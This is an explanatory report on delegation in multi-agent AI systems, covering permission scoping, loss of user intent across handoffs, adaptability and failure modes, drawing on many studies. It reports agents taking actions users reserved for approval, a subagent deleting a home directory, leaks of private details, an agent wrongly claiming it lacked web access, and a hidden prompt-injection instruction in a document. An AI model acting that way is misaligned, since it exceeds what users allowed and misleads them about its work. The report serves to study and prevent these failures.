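Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* and OpenAI's *Subagents*, the user guides to delegation in Claude Code and Codex, show how much of a subagent's work someone else can decide.

| Aspect | Example |
|---|---|
| Goal | A Codex reviewer looks for bugs, security risks and missing tests |
| Method | A Codex explorer traces how the code runs and proposes fixes only if its parent agent asks |
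| Tools | Claude Code's Explore subagent can search files but not change them |
| Budget | Claude Code users can cap a subagent's turns, and Codex gives each worker in a batch job 30 minutes by default |
| Contacts | In a three-stage pipeline that Li and Wang also tested, only the first agent speaks to the customer |
| Further delegation | By default, a Codex subagent can't start subagents of its own |

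The orchestrator sets some of these limits when it delegates. Claude, for example, tells Explore how thoroughly to search. Users or their employers set other limits in advance, and the orchestrator has to work within them.

Software enforces some limits, while others depend on the subagent following its instructions. An explorer might propose a fix when told not to, but in read-only mode it can't edit a file. If a Codex subagent needs approval for an action, the request goes to the user, even if the user is looking at a different agent's work. If nobody is available to approve it, the action fails and the error goes back to the parent agent, which has to find another way or report the problem.

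### A proposal for how much latitude to give

In *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind propose principles for setting these limits. They distinguish delegation from dividing up a task because an agent that delegates also transfers authority (the right to act), responsibility (the duty to get the work done) and accountability (having to answer for the result). The agent can ask for "atomic execution", where the other agent follows a strict specification for a narrow task, or it can leave the task open-ended and let the other agent choose its own subgoals.

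How much freedom an agent keeps should depend on the task, especially on how easily its results can be checked and undone. An agent that writes a function for an existing test suite can have wide latitude, because a bad function fails the tests and is easy to discard. An agent that emails customers should have less, because nobody can take the emails back. Open-ended research does little direct harm if it goes wrong, but it is hard to check, so it requires either a trusted agent or a laborious review.

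If a result would be too hard to verify, Tomašev and colleagues want the orchestrator to keep splitting the task until every piece has a precise check, such as a unit test or a formal proof. Each agent then has a smaller job and less discretion, and the system needs less human review. This approach won't work for every goal, because every fact in a research report may pass its check while the conclusion is still wrong.

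They also borrow three ideas from the study of human organisations. One is span of control, the number of workers one manager can supervise well. For AI systems, it limits how many subagents an orchestrator can coordinate and how many agents a person can oversee.

An authority gradient is a gap in rank or experience that hinders communication. The term comes from aviation, where junior crew may hesitate to correct a captain. Similarly, a capable orchestrator might overestimate a weaker subagent's knowledge and send it a vague instruction. The subagent might comply without objecting, since language models tend to follow instructions and agree with whoever gives them.

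The zone of indifference is the range of orders that a subordinate carries out without question. Tomašev and colleagues say that for current models, it covers nearly everything that doesn't trigger a safety filter or break a system instruction. They want agents to question more of the requests that are technically safe but ambiguous in context.

Tomašev and colleagues recommend steeper authority gradients for irreversible tasks, but a steep gradient also discourages subordinates from pointing out mistakes, which matter most when nobody can undo them.

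Tomašev and colleagues proposed this framework but ran no experiments to test it. Parts of their design, such as markets where agents bid for work and post financial bonds, go well beyond the products described above.

### An ambiguous request in a chain of agents

Suppose a user tells agent A, a personal assistant, to "clear out the old customer records before the audit". A asks agent B, which manages the database, to remove inactive customers. B tells agent C to delete every customer who has bought nothing since 2023. Each instruction is more precise than the last, but only because an agent guessed the missing details. The user may have wanted to archive the records or use a different cutoff.

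A is in the best position to stop and ask, because it has the user's own words and can reach the user. If A misses the ambiguity, B should ask A whether "remove" means archive or delete. C can't detect the ambiguity, because its instruction is clear, but it can tell that the deletion is permanent.

Tomašev and colleagues propose a "liability firebreak", a point in the delegation chain where an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down or stop and get new authority from the human. An AI agent has no money to pay for a mistake, so in practice a company would have to accept the liability on its behalf.

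Stopping to ask too often is also a problem, because people who receive too many requests start to approve them without thinking. Tomašev and colleagues would therefore interrupt the user mainly when a step is critical or uncertain. C could avoid interrupting the user if it had the authority to archive the records instead, since the user could restore them later.

### Authority that narrows at each step

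A firebreak works only if the system recognises that it has reached one. Limits on permissions can protect the user even when no agent notices a problem. In July 2026, a user asked a Codex agent to clean up one project folder, and a subagent deleted most of the user's home directory. *MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI traced the deletion to an agent that had full access to the file system, although the request had never authorised that access.

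*Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) describes several ways to limit delegated permission. A scope limit restricts the agent to certain actions or files. A condition might let it read email only from inside the company network, and a time limit makes the permission expire. A depth limit K controls how far the agent can pass the permission on, and K = 0 forbids further delegation. Some permissions can also require approval from several people.

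In their main example, Alice, a software developer, delegates to an agent called Planner, which delegates parts of the work to DocReader and Copilot. The table adds a depth limit to their example and confines DocReader and Copilot to one project.

| Who | Permitted actions | Where | Until | Further delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Everything her job allows | All her projects | No limit | Yes |
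| Planner | View documents, change code | Her department's projects | 11:59 pm | One step |
| DocReader | View documents | Project X | 11:59 pm | None |
| Copilot | Change code | Project X | 11:59 pm | None |

Before each action, the authorisation software checks that an unbroken chain of valid delegations leads back to a person who has the permission. It also checks that every condition still holds and that the agent's current scope covers the file. If Alice's delegation to Planner expires, DocReader and Copilot lose their access too.

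Suppose someone has hidden an instruction in a design document to push the project's code to production. DocReader may treat the instruction as legitimate but has no access to the code. Copilot does have access, so it could still carry out the instruction if DocReader reported it to Planner and Planner passed it on. Permissions limit what a misled agent can do but don't ensure that it follows the user's intent.

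Ibrahim and Li prove that, under stated conditions, an agent can access something only if a human at the start of its delegation chain can too. In their largest test, the median check took less than 7 milliseconds. They did not test whether agents can still finish their work under these limits.

### How much of the user's intent survives

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) offers a simple model of how intent erodes. If each handoff loses a share ε of it, the share lost after k handoffs is

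1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ

If each handoff loses 3%, a chain loses about 14% after five handoffs and 26% after ten. The 3% is hypothetical, and the formula assumes every handoff loses the same share.

Xu and colleagues used 600 simulated office tasks to measure how often agents overstep a user's limits. In one task, the user asks the agents to check and prepare a batch of supplier payments, but to send nothing without approval. The agents have tools for both preparing and sending the payments. Nobody attacks the system or tries to trick it.

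The table gives averages over five models. "Forbidden actions" is the share of tasks in which an agent did something the user had reserved for later approval.

| Design | Forbidden actions | All required work done |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 0.4% | 85.1% |
| Network of peers | 0.7% | 86.1% |
| Hierarchy, one level | 2.7% | 93.9% |
| Hierarchy, two levels | 11.7% | 98.1% |
| Hierarchy, three levels | 19.8% | 98.6% |

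Hierarchies finished more of the work but took forbidden actions far more often. Adding a third level led to more forbidden actions and almost no extra finished work. The number of agents doesn't explain the forbidden actions, because a network of eight peers had as many agents carrying out tasks as the three-level hierarchy but took forbidden actions in only 0.6% of tasks.

Xu and colleagues blame the way supervisors restate the request before it reaches the agents with the tools. An AI judge read the records of each run to find where the user's limit first weakened or disappeared. Even in three-level hierarchies, this happened at the first handoff in 72% of cases. If losses were equal at every level, only about a third would occur there, so the simple formula describes these systems poorly.

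Results from one mixed team support their explanation. When GPT-5.6 Sol led a hierarchy, it often weakened or dropped the limit, but subagents running on the same model rarely overstepped, so forbidden actions occurred in 1.0% of tasks. The rate rose to 24.9% when Sol led subagents running on the smaller GPT-5.4 Nano, compared with 9.4% in hierarchies made up entirely of Nano agents.

But lost limits can't explain most of the violations by other models. In three-level hierarchies of Qwen3.7 Plus agents, forbidden actions occurred in 33.5% of tasks, while the judge found a weakened or missing limit in only 1.3%. The judge missed about one in six losses when compared with human labels, far too few to explain the difference. Most of these agents apparently received the limit and acted anyway. They may have taken a supervisor's order as the user's approval, which would be an example of a wide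 zone of indifference, but the experiment doesn't test this.

Xu and colleagues then compared two defences. In one, a separate agent turned the user's original request into a list of permissions, and software checked every action against that list. This defence reduced forbidden actions with every combination of models. It blocked at most 3.5% of the necessary actions and changed the completion rate by at most 4.5 percentage points.

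In the other defence, each agent passed a list of permissions down the chain and could narrow it but not widen it, much as in Alice's example. This stopped all forbidden actions, but it also blocked up to 54.5% of the necessary ones and lowered completion by as much as 36.3 points. The supervisors couldn't predict what the agents below them would need, so they withheld too much. Letting agents decide how much to narrow permissions at each step is therefore risky. The test is less informative about limits that a person sets. All requests for confirmation were also approved automatically, so the test doesn't show how often a real user would have intervened.

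### Lost facts and weakened rules

Handoffs can lose information that a rule depends on, even if the agents still have the rule. All of Li and Wang's agents had the bank's policy, but some of the facts that triggered it had to cross two handoffs. With Qwen2.5-32B, the pipeline lost 9 of the 16 such facts it discovered, and the orchestrated team lost 22 of 26. The single agent, which had no handoffs, discovered 16 and lost none. With GPT-4.1 mini, the pipeline lost only 1 of 30 and the team 1 of 18.

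Some teams failed to investigate a hidden owner because the warning sign had disappeared. Others needlessly escalated the case of a customer who had the same name as a politician. One agent had found that the two had different birth dates and nationalities, but the agent that made the decision never received this information. Only 8 of the 596 main runs handled the whole case correctly, so both models were too weak for the job, and stronger ones may lose less information.

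Summaries lose restrictions on how a fact may be used more easily than they lose the fact itself. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Without Rules*, scored how well phrases such as "for the coordinator only" survived in summaries, from 0 (lost) to 1 (kept in full). The average was about 0.80 when summaries had no length limit and 0.57 when they were limited to 25 words. The facts survived almost completely. A single agent that could read every restriction in full also disclosed private details, so handoffs aren't the only cause of leaks.

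Agents leaked private details in 38% to 73% of cases, depending on the model, when a restriction was as vague as "use discretion", and in under 15% when it was explicit. But simply putting a handoff into a fixed data format did not reliably help, as Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) note in *Signed but Not Safe*.

A rule can also lose its force while staying in the text. In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026), Sun, Wang and colleagues give the example of a document that nobody may send out before a security review. The handoff mentions the missing approval but describes it as a formality, and the next agent tries to send the document. Sun and colleagues ran 1,296 such episodes, each starting with a reviewer correctly identifying the problem. After a simulated series of compressed handoffs, the requirement had lost its force in 97.2% of cases, and the last agent chose a forbidden action in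 31.9%.

Sun and colleagues could largely repair the damage by restoring four pieces of information: that work must stop, what is missing, who can provide it and what to do meanwhile. On a set of damaged handoffs, this cut the rate of forbidden actions from 85.2% to zero. Telling the last agent to check for authorisation cut the rate to 1.6% without any repair, so a good outcome doesn't show that the handoff was sound. The rates overstate the danger in ordinary use, because Sun and colleagues chose kinds of handoff likely to weaken a rule and told the last agent not to let mere caveats stop it.

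*Harness as a Language* (2026) describes agents that were told to copy the user's request word for word but still lost or garbled parts of it after several delegations. Having software attach the original text is safer, because no agent then has to reproduce it.

The loss rates in these studies range from 3% to 97%, so there is no typical value to use in the simple formula. The studies also measured the loss of specific facts and prohibitions, which is easier to score than the loss of a user's broader purpose.

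### Is the whole system an agent?

When a supervisor fails to pass on a limit and a subagent then breaks it, fault is hard to assign. Li and Wang observe that the component that commits the violation is not the one that failed. Tomašev and colleagues would hold each agent accountable for everything it delegates. Another approach is to treat the whole system as a single agent.

In Franklin and Rachman's *Q&A* (2026), the philosopher Christian List, who helped develop the idea of group agency, says that an agent must represent its environment, have goals, and be able to pursue them by interacting with that environment. A company can meet these conditions, but a crowd moving through a square doesn't, even if it shows patterns that no individual intended. By this standard, an orchestrated system is a plausible group agent, because its plan and shared files represent the situation, the user supplies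 the goal, and the subagents act on the world with their tools.

List acknowledges a common objection that attributing goals to a team is just a metaphor. In a centralised team, the goal and the plan are in the orchestrator's context, and we can explain what the rest of the team does from the messages between agents, so it isn't obvious what attributing a goal to the team as well would add. The objection is weaker for a team without an orchestrator, such as the agents that wrote Carlini's C compiler, which coordinated through files in a shared folder.

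List points out that the law already treats companies as persons, which helps when a company causes harm for which no employee, manager or director is individually liable. Corporate liability fills this "responsibility gap" by making the company itself pay. This is a reason to treat some groups as agents in law, but it doesn't settle whether they literally have goals. Corporate liability works partly because courts can take a company's assets, and List leaves open what the equivalent sanction would be for an AI system.

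## Can an orchestrated system change course when conditions change?

Sapkota and colleagues rate teams of agents as more adaptable than single agents, but that claim is largely untested. Most experiments on adaptation use one agent. In the clearest direct comparison so far, five of six teams did worse than a single agent when every agent ran on the same model, and the sixth team solved about one more task.

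### From a change to a new plan

Suppose six subagents are each looking up either rents or wages in one of three cities. The one researching wages in the first city can find only regional figures, because the statistics office has stopped publishing figures for cities. It has to notice that its numbers cover the wrong area, work out why, and report this to the orchestrator. The orchestrator then has to decide whether to use regional figures throughout. Because rents and wages have to cover the same area, switching would mean redirecting the other five subagents and discarding the city figures they have already found.

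A single agent that makes the same discovery can change its next search without writing a report or waiting for a reply, and no other agent is still following the old plan. But it still has to notice the problem, diagnose it and think of an alternative.

In a team, the first delay comes before the orchestrator knows about the problem. Many orchestrators can't change a subagent's instructions until it finishes. *Proactive Agentic Orchestration*, which presents a system called POrchestra, calculates how long the wait can be. If a subagent runs for H steps and a problem is equally likely to arise at any point, the average wait is H/2 steps. The probability that the orchestrator can respond within δ steps is

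min(1, δ/H)

If a subagent always runs for its full 30 steps, the average wait is 15 steps, and the chance of a response within three steps is 10%. The wait is shorter if the subagent stops and reports as soon as it gets stuck, but replacing it with a new subagent loses the record of its work. A subagent that can solve the problem itself doesn't need to wait.

Information also goes out of date as it passes between agents. A subagent's report describes conditions when it was written, and the other subagents keep following their old instructions until the orchestrator sends new ones.

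An orchestrated system can change its plan without discarding all its earlier work. In *Colombo* (2026), a research system for optimisation problems, the orchestrator may abandon an approach when an agent refutes a conjecture behind it, but it keeps any useful results from the failed attempt.

### The same changes for single agents and teams

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) is a test from Meta in which the situation changes while an agent works. The agent operates a simulated phone with 12 apps, such as email, a calendar and a cab service. Time passes while the agent thinks, and messages can arrive at any moment. In one adaptability task, the user plans to view a property with a friend, and the agent has to update the calendar if the friend suggests a different property or time.

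The best single agent, Claude 4 Sonnet with extended thinking, completed 42.1% of the adaptability tasks and 62.1% of the tasks that mainly required a long series of actions in the right order.

*Proactive Agentic Orchestration* compares single agents and teams on these adaptability tasks. The table shows success rates in percent, and the column headings name the model that did the work. The single agent shown is the better of the two tested.

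| Design | Gemini 3 Flash | DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 28.1 | 21.9 | 37.5 |
| Two teams set up before the task starts | 0 and 9.4 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Three teams that replan when a subagent finishes or hits an error | 18.8 to 25.0 | 12.5 to 25.0 | 3.1 to 25.0 |
| POrchestra | 31.3 | 43.8 | 46.9 |

POrchestra's subagents can pause at any point and tell the orchestrator what is wrong, what they need and what evidence they have. The orchestrator can then change the subtask, the tools, the context or the budget, and the same subagent continues with its record of work intact.

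The Gemini column is the fairest comparison because the orchestrator, the subagents and the single agent all ran on the same model. The scores suggest there were about 32 tasks, so POrchestra's lead in that column is one task. With the DeepSeek models, it leads by about seven tasks and three. But the orchestrator in those teams still ran on Gemini, so each team combined two models while the single agent had only one. Gemini alone scored 28.1%, so access to a better model doesn't explain these leads, though combining two models might.

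With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, POrchestra cost 36% less per task than the single agent and scored 11 points higher across all the Gaia2 tasks in the comparison, so extra spending doesn't explain its advantage either, at least with this model. The results suggest that a team can adapt well if its subagents can ask for changes while they work. They don't support the broader claim that teams generally adapt better, since most of the teams adapted worse.

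One task shows why asking was necessary and how it helped. The user wanted to meet Deniz at a wine bar. The agents had to add the meeting to the calendar and email a confirmation. If Deniz accepted within three minutes, they also had to book a cab and message a group of colleagues.

POrchestra's orchestrator at first gave its subagent only the tools for the calendar entry, the email and a message to the user. The subagent paused three times as new emails arrived. The orchestrator gave it the missing tools, and they worked out together that two of the emails came from other people. When Deniz's reply came, the subagent thought the three minutes were up, but it asked before stopping. The orchestrator told it to read the reply, and the subagent then booked the cab and messaged the group.

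A rival team, AOrchestra, can replan only between subagents. Its first subagent waited three minutes, concluded that nobody had accepted, and then finished. A second subagent checked the inbox and reached the same conclusion, so the team never booked the cab.

A single agent with every tool from the start wouldn't have needed to ask for more. Some of POrchestra's adaptability therefore compensates for a problem that delegation created.

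Gaia2 also has an agent-to-agent mode, in which subagents replace the apps and the main agent has to send them messages instead of using the apps directly. GPT-5 with high reasoning effort averaged 48.2% over the five main types of task when it worked alone, but scored 17.9% in this mode. Claude 4 Sonnet's score fell from 37.6% to 27.9%, while the much weaker Llama 4 Maverick's rose slightly, from 7.3% to 9.2%.

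These comparisons are rough because the agent-to-agent mode uses fewer of the tasks. The scores also combine all task types, so they don't separately measure how well the teams adapted to changes.

### When a separate planner helps a stuck agent

An agent that has spent a long time on one approach may keep trying variations of it, while a planner with a separate context might find a different approach.

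*Proactive Agentic Orchestration* describes a subagent that had to find Greenland's estimated population for 2020, as given on Wikipedia on 1 January 2021. It could search the web and read pages, but the current Wikipedia page had only newer figures. After 26 actions, most of them similar searches, it asked for access to old versions of the page. The orchestrator gave it a tool for running code and an example of how to query Wikipedia's page history. The subagent found the answer, 56,081, with its next action.

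The orchestrator supplied what the subagent lacked, but the subagent had worked out for itself that it needed the old versions, and it lacked the code tool only because the orchestrator had not assigned it one. A single agent with that tool might have solved the problem sooner or might have kept searching for just as long.

A more systematic test in POrchestra removed subagents' access to tools at random during a task. The teams recovered in 92% of cases, and the orchestrator stepped in after 1.67 steps on average. Checking on the subagents at fixed intervals also helped, and more frequent checks led to more recoveries, but at a higher cost. The test compared ways of alerting an orchestrator, so it doesn't show how a single agent would have coped.

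Planners can also replace a whole plan. *HTN-Orchestrate* (2026) describes a system that rebuilds its network of subtasks when the first version can't answer a question, while keeping what its agents have found. The system rebuilt the network for 35 questions and eventually answered 27 of them correctly. A failed plan therefore need not end the task, but rebuilding also involved more research, which alone might explain some of the 27 correct answers.

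The same system normally waits for early results before it plans the later subtasks. When it had to plan them in advance, accuracy fell only from 92.0% to 90.5%.

A single agent can also replan. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026) divided one agent's work into planning, acting and replanning, then tested it on 104 tasks on live websites, such as finding a shop's opening hours. If a subgoal still failed after several attempts, the agent decided whether to continue from the last successful step or replace the plan.

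One round of replanning substantially improved subgoal completion and overall success with GPT-5 nano, but it helped Gemini 2.5 Flash very little. The new plans were less similar to human-written plans. For plans in ordinary language, the share of human steps with an exact match fell from 60.6% to 56.1%. But the new plans were easier to carry out, probably because the agent had by then seen how the website worked.

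Aghzal and colleagues did not introduce a change partway through a task, so the agent was recovering from failed steps on unpredictable websites. A second plan also gave the agent more attempts. GPT-5 nano completed only 36.4% of the tasks even with plans that people had written or corrected. An orchestrator that replans well would also be limited if its subagents couldn't carry out the new plan.

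### Noticing a change and knowing what to do about it

Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, studied where adaptation breaks down by testing single agents that worked through a command line. Their method, AGNI, starts with a successful run and looks for something the agent took for granted, such as permission to write to a certain folder. It then changes the environment to make this false, without telling the agent. The goal stays the same, and AGNI keeps the changed task only if the original solution fails and another one works.

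Seven models attempted 345 pairs of original and changed tasks, with five attempts at each. Average success was lower on the changed tasks in all three sets, falling from 84.1% to 53.4%, from 63.6% to 37.6% and from 56.2% to 39.8%.

Models that did well on the original tasks did not always do well on the changed ones. On the first set, GPT-5.4 mini solved 94.5% of the original tasks and Kimi 2.6 solved 92.7%. On the changed tasks, GPT-5.4 mini solved 61.9% and Kimi 2.6 solved 74.7%.

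Models often noticed the change but failed to adapt to it. GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.20 both recognised it in about 80% of their runs. GPT-5.5 diagnosed the cause in 78.5% of runs and revised its strategy in 77.5%, while Grok diagnosed the cause in only 55.3% and revised its strategy in only 47.1%. Weaker models more often repeated an approach that had already failed. Another AI model labelled these stages, so the exact percentages are less certain than the success rates.

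When Singh and colleagues told the agents exactly what had changed, the agents recovered 71.7% of the lost performance on average. This suggests that an orchestrator that already knew about a change could help a subagent a great deal by describing it. But if the subagent reports only that a command failed, the orchestrator has to work out what changed with less evidence than the subagent has.

The size of the drop shows how agents cope with changes chosen to break a working solution, but not how often ordinary changes would break one.

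Training also made a single agent more adaptable. Singh and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 8,000 tasks. When they replaced half of these with deliberately changed tasks, its success on new changed tasks rose from 11.1% to 27.6%, and its success on ordinary tasks stayed about the same. A fair test of whether adaptability requires a team would compare the team with a single agent trained this way.

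Tools can also change their behaviour without producing an error. In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested nine models as single agents on a benchmark called ToolMaze. Each of its 400 tasks has one version without faults and four with different kinds of fault. A fault could be visible, such as an error message, or hidden, such as a negative number of items in stock, and either temporary or permanent.

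To recover, the agent had to retry after a temporary fault or work around a permanent one. If no workaround existed, the right response was to stop. The table shows how often agents recovered after a prompt warned them that tools might fail.

| Fault | Temporary | Permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Visible error | 81% | 38% |
| Plausible but wrong result | 28% | 18% |

The warning greatly improved some models' completion rates. With temporary visible faults, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 49.0% of tasks without the warning and 75.5% with it, close to the 77.0% it achieved without any faults. With temporary hidden faults, it completed 5.75% without the warning and only 27.75% with it.

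Among the six open-weight models, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of about 18 percentage points in ordinary task success but only 5 points in recovery. A better model may therefore improve a team's ordinary results much more than its ability to handle surprises.

Zhu and colleagues did not test teams of agents. A second agent might catch a wrong result that the first one accepted, but it might also see only a short report that leaves out the details that would reveal the error.

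### Replanning too late or too often

An agent can know that its plan is out of date and still follow it. *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (Goel, Ellendula and colleagues, 2026) studies this in a cooking game where a language-model agent works with an unfamiliar partner. The game has no orchestrator, and the agent has to infer what its partner is doing from the partner's movements.

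Their system, BayesBeliefAgent, assigns a probability to each job the partner might be doing and updates it with Bayes' rule:

new probability ∝ old probability × probability of the observed actions if the partner is doing that job

For example, suppose the agent thinks there is a 90% chance that its partner is chopping and a 10% chance that it is washing up. The partner then walks to the sink, a move that has a 5% chance if it is chopping and an 80% chance if it is washing up. The new probability of chopping is 0.045/(0.045 + 0.08), or 36%.

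Before updating its best guess, the agent also checks how unlikely the movement was under that guess. If the movement was very unlikely, and the guess had been stable and confident, the agent interrupts its current job and makes a new plan. These extra conditions stop it from replanning after every odd movement.

In an open kitchen, BayesBeliefAgent and an older agent, ProAgent, both identified the partner's job correctly almost 80% of the time. But in the decisions where it was right, ProAgent still chose or continued a job that didn't fit with its partner's 41% of the time, compared with 20% for BayesBeliefAgent. An orchestrator could similarly read a report correctly but fail to change the plan.

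Constant replanning can also be wasteful. With one group of partners, BayesBeliefAgent, which replans selectively, did so twice per game and scored 1,533, while an agent that replanned every ten steps did so 43 times and scored 1,490. That difference is negligible given how much scores varied between games. But with another group in the same kitchen, the agent that replanned every ten steps scored 515, compared with 337 for BayesBeliefAgent.

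Both approaches scored close to zero in a kitchen where the two cooks depended closely on each other. Goel and colleagues attribute this partly to the language model's weak planning, which better timing can't fix. They did not compare pairs of agents with a single agent doing all the cooking, so their results can inform decisions about when to replan but not about whether to delegate.

### Preparing a system for a new kind of task

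Adapting during a task is different from preparing a system for a new kind of work. If the owners of the automated house in Sapkota and colleagues' example bought an electric car, an engineer could add an agent to manage charging and tell the orchestrator when to use it, without rewriting the heating or security agents. Because the engineer would make this change between tasks, delays in reporting and reassigning work would matter much less.

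Replacing specialists can help. In Gaia2's agent-to-agent mode, a team of only Llama 4 Maverick agents scored 8.5%, and a team of only Claude 4 Sonnet agents scored 29.3%. The two mixed teams, which used Claude as either the main agent or the subagents, scored 16.2% and 18.3%. The text and the table in Froger and colleagues' paper differ on which mixed team got which score, but either replacement roughly doubled the all-Llama team's success rate.

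These replacements show that engineers can improve one part of a team without changing the rest. They aren't evidence that specialisation helps, because they brought in a stronger model.

A team that suits one kind of work may not suit another. In *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*, the planner-executor pair using Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 6.8 points higher than a single agent on the business platform ERPNext, where tasks often involve records that depend on one another. On another platform, ServiceNow, the single agent did slightly better.

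A single agent can also take on new work if engineers give it another tool or one of the skills that Anthropic recommends. A fair test, which none of the experiments above ran, would add a specialist to a team, give a single agent that specialist's instructions and tools, and compare how well each handled the new work and how much effort each change took.

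## What happens when one agent or one message fails?

Parts of an orchestrated system can fail even when the task and its environment stay the same. An agent may crash, a message may get lost, or a subagent may return a wrong result that the other agents accept. Dividing a job among agents adds places where these failures can happen. Giving several agents the same job makes the system less vulnerable to them, because one agent can cover for another.

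### Dividing work and duplicating it

Suppose a job needs five subagents to each complete a different part. If each succeeds 95% of the time and their failures are independent, the whole job succeeds about 77% of the time (0.95⁵).

Now suppose two agents each attempt the whole job, again with a 95% chance of success, and one good result is enough. The job fails only if both agents fail, so it succeeds with probability 1 − 0.05², or 99.75%.

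A system can also combine the two. If ten agents formed two separate teams of five, at least one team would finish the job about 95% of the time. If they formed five pairs instead, with a spare agent for each part, the job would succeed 98.8% of the time. The pairs do better because they can lose one agent from every part and still finish, while losing one agent from each team makes both teams fail. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) describes a similar design, which breaks a task down and requires redundant agents to reach a consensus.

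A spare agent helps only if the system can detect that the first result is bad. A crash is easy to notice, but a wrong answer may look like a right one. If two agents disagree, the system needs a way to choose between their answers.

Dividing a task among agents makes a system less robust when each additional agent or message adds its own risk, such as a misread instruction or a report that never arrives. If the failures come from the work itself, and any agent would get each of five parts wrong 5% of the time, a single agent doing all five parts succeeds 77% of the time, the same as five agents doing one part each. Similarly, if agents crash at a steady rate per hour, five agents working for one hour each run the same total risk as one agent working for five hours.

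### Fourteen types of failure

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied seven frameworks for building teams of agents on more than 200 tasks, with six expert annotators. From 150 records of runs, they derived 14 types of failure in three groups, and later used them to label a dataset of 1,642 records.

| Group | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| System design | Agents disobey the task or their role, repeat steps, lose the conversation's history or don't know when to stop | Asked for a word game with a new word each day, a team wrote one with a fixed list of words |
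| Misalignment between agents | Agents restart the conversation, don't ask for clarification, drift off the task, withhold information, ignore each other or act against their own reasoning | One agent didn't tell its supervisor what format a username needed, the supervisor didn't ask, and the login failed |
| Verification | Agents stop too early, check too little or approve a wrong result | A team checked that its chess program compiled, but not that it followed the rules of chess |

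The middle group is the only one in which most failures require a second agent. A single agent can also ignore part of a request, repeat itself or stop too early, so the catalogue doesn't show how many of these failures delegation caused. It is also based on failures of older models. Cemri and colleagues argue that better models alone won't remove the failures, because a badly organised team can fail even if its members are capable.

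Some later work supports the emphasis on checking. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applies the same 14 failure types to agents that use newer models to carry out investigations. Incorrect verification separated failed runs from successful ones better than any other type. It occurred in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones with Gemini 3 Flash, and in 94% and 50% with GPT-OSS-120B. Some of the gap between failed and successful runs is to be expected, since a run that ends with a wrong result usually had a check that missed the error.

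*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) extended the work to agents that serve different people or organisations, such as a buyer's agent and a seller's agent. The researchers identified 20 types of failure in more than 2,500 runs with models as recent as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They found no case in which an agent refetched a document or went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim.

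In one kind of case, an agent reported that it had no access to the web because its browser tool was switched off, although it could have fetched pages from the command line. The other agents accepted this, and nobody tried again. Shekkizhar and colleagues conclude that such a system is only as reliable as its least reliable member, unless the rules of the exchange require a check. If the job needs every agent to succeed, the system is even less reliable than that. The five agents in the example above are each 95% reliable, but together they are only 77% reliable.

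These findings may not fully apply to an orchestrated team, which has one user and can include an agent whose job is to check the others. Research on the subject is also thin. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reviewed 27 papers on AI agent failures, and only two dealt mainly with coordination between agents.

### Lost and damaged messages

Reading records of failed runs shows what went wrong but not what would have prevented it. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, instead damaged messages deliberately and followed the consequences. Their 100 tasks included looking things up on a shopping site, administering a website and repairing software. They ran them on three models and three layouts:

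- Sequential: a planner instructs a worker, the worker sends its evidence to a verifier, and the verifier reports to an agent that makes the final decision.
- Hierarchical: a supervisor instructs the worker, receives the evidence, checks it and decides.
- Flat: the same chain as the sequential layout, plus a direct route from the worker to the deciding agent.

The name "flat" is misleading because the layout still contains the chain of agents. Comparing the flat layout with the sequential one tests the value of one extra route.

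A message could fail in five ways: it could never arrive, miss its deadline, lose part of its content, arrive with altered content, or be replaced by an out-of-date one. The table shows how many percentage points the flat layout added to the success rate, depending on which message had the fault.

| Fault | Gain over sequential | Gain over hierarchical |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to the worker lost | 0.5 or less | 0.5 or less |
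| Result of a tool call lost | 0.7 or less | 0.7 or less |
| Worker's evidence lost | 66.5 | 66.6 |
| Worker's evidence altered | 42.3 | 41.3 |

The layout hardly matters for the first two faults because they occur before the routes divide. If the worker never receives its instruction, it produces no evidence, so having a second route doesn't help. Once the evidence exists, the direct route can deliver it even if the message to the verifier is lost.

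The size of the gain reflects the experiment's design, in which the direct route carried a copy of the evidence from before the fault, so a single fault could never damage both routes. In a smaller follow-up, all 18 flat runs succeeded when the fault affected one route, and none did when it affected both. A second route gives little protection if both routes use the same failing network connection.

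Under faults, the flat layout completed 53.0% of runs on average, while the sequential and hierarchical layouts completed 3.3% and 3.2%. The gap is this large partly because five of the six fault conditions in the main experiment affected the worker's evidence, where the direct route helps. It would have been smaller if more of the faults had affected the instructions.

Repeated lookups can provide backup, as an extra route can. In the website administration tasks, the worker looks up tables repeatedly, so it can often recover from losing one. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues examined 110 sequential and hierarchical runs with DeepSeek V4 Flash that lost the result of a tool call. In 82 of them, the worker later received another table, and 74 of those runs succeeded. All 28 runs without a later table failed. A single agent can also repeat a lookup, so this backup doesn't require a team.

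### Failures that nobody notices

In the same experiments, 20.7% of the failures with complete records gave no immediate sign that anything was wrong. The share was 76.2% when a message had lost part of its content and 26.3% when its content had changed. It was zero when the worker's evidence arrived late or not at all, because an agent was left waiting for a message.

In one run, the worker's message reached the verifier without three required pieces of evidence. The message was still readable, and the verifier accepted it. The team's final answer was correct, but the study counted the run as a failure because the evidence was missing. A user who wanted only the answer would therefore have seen fewer failures than the study counted.

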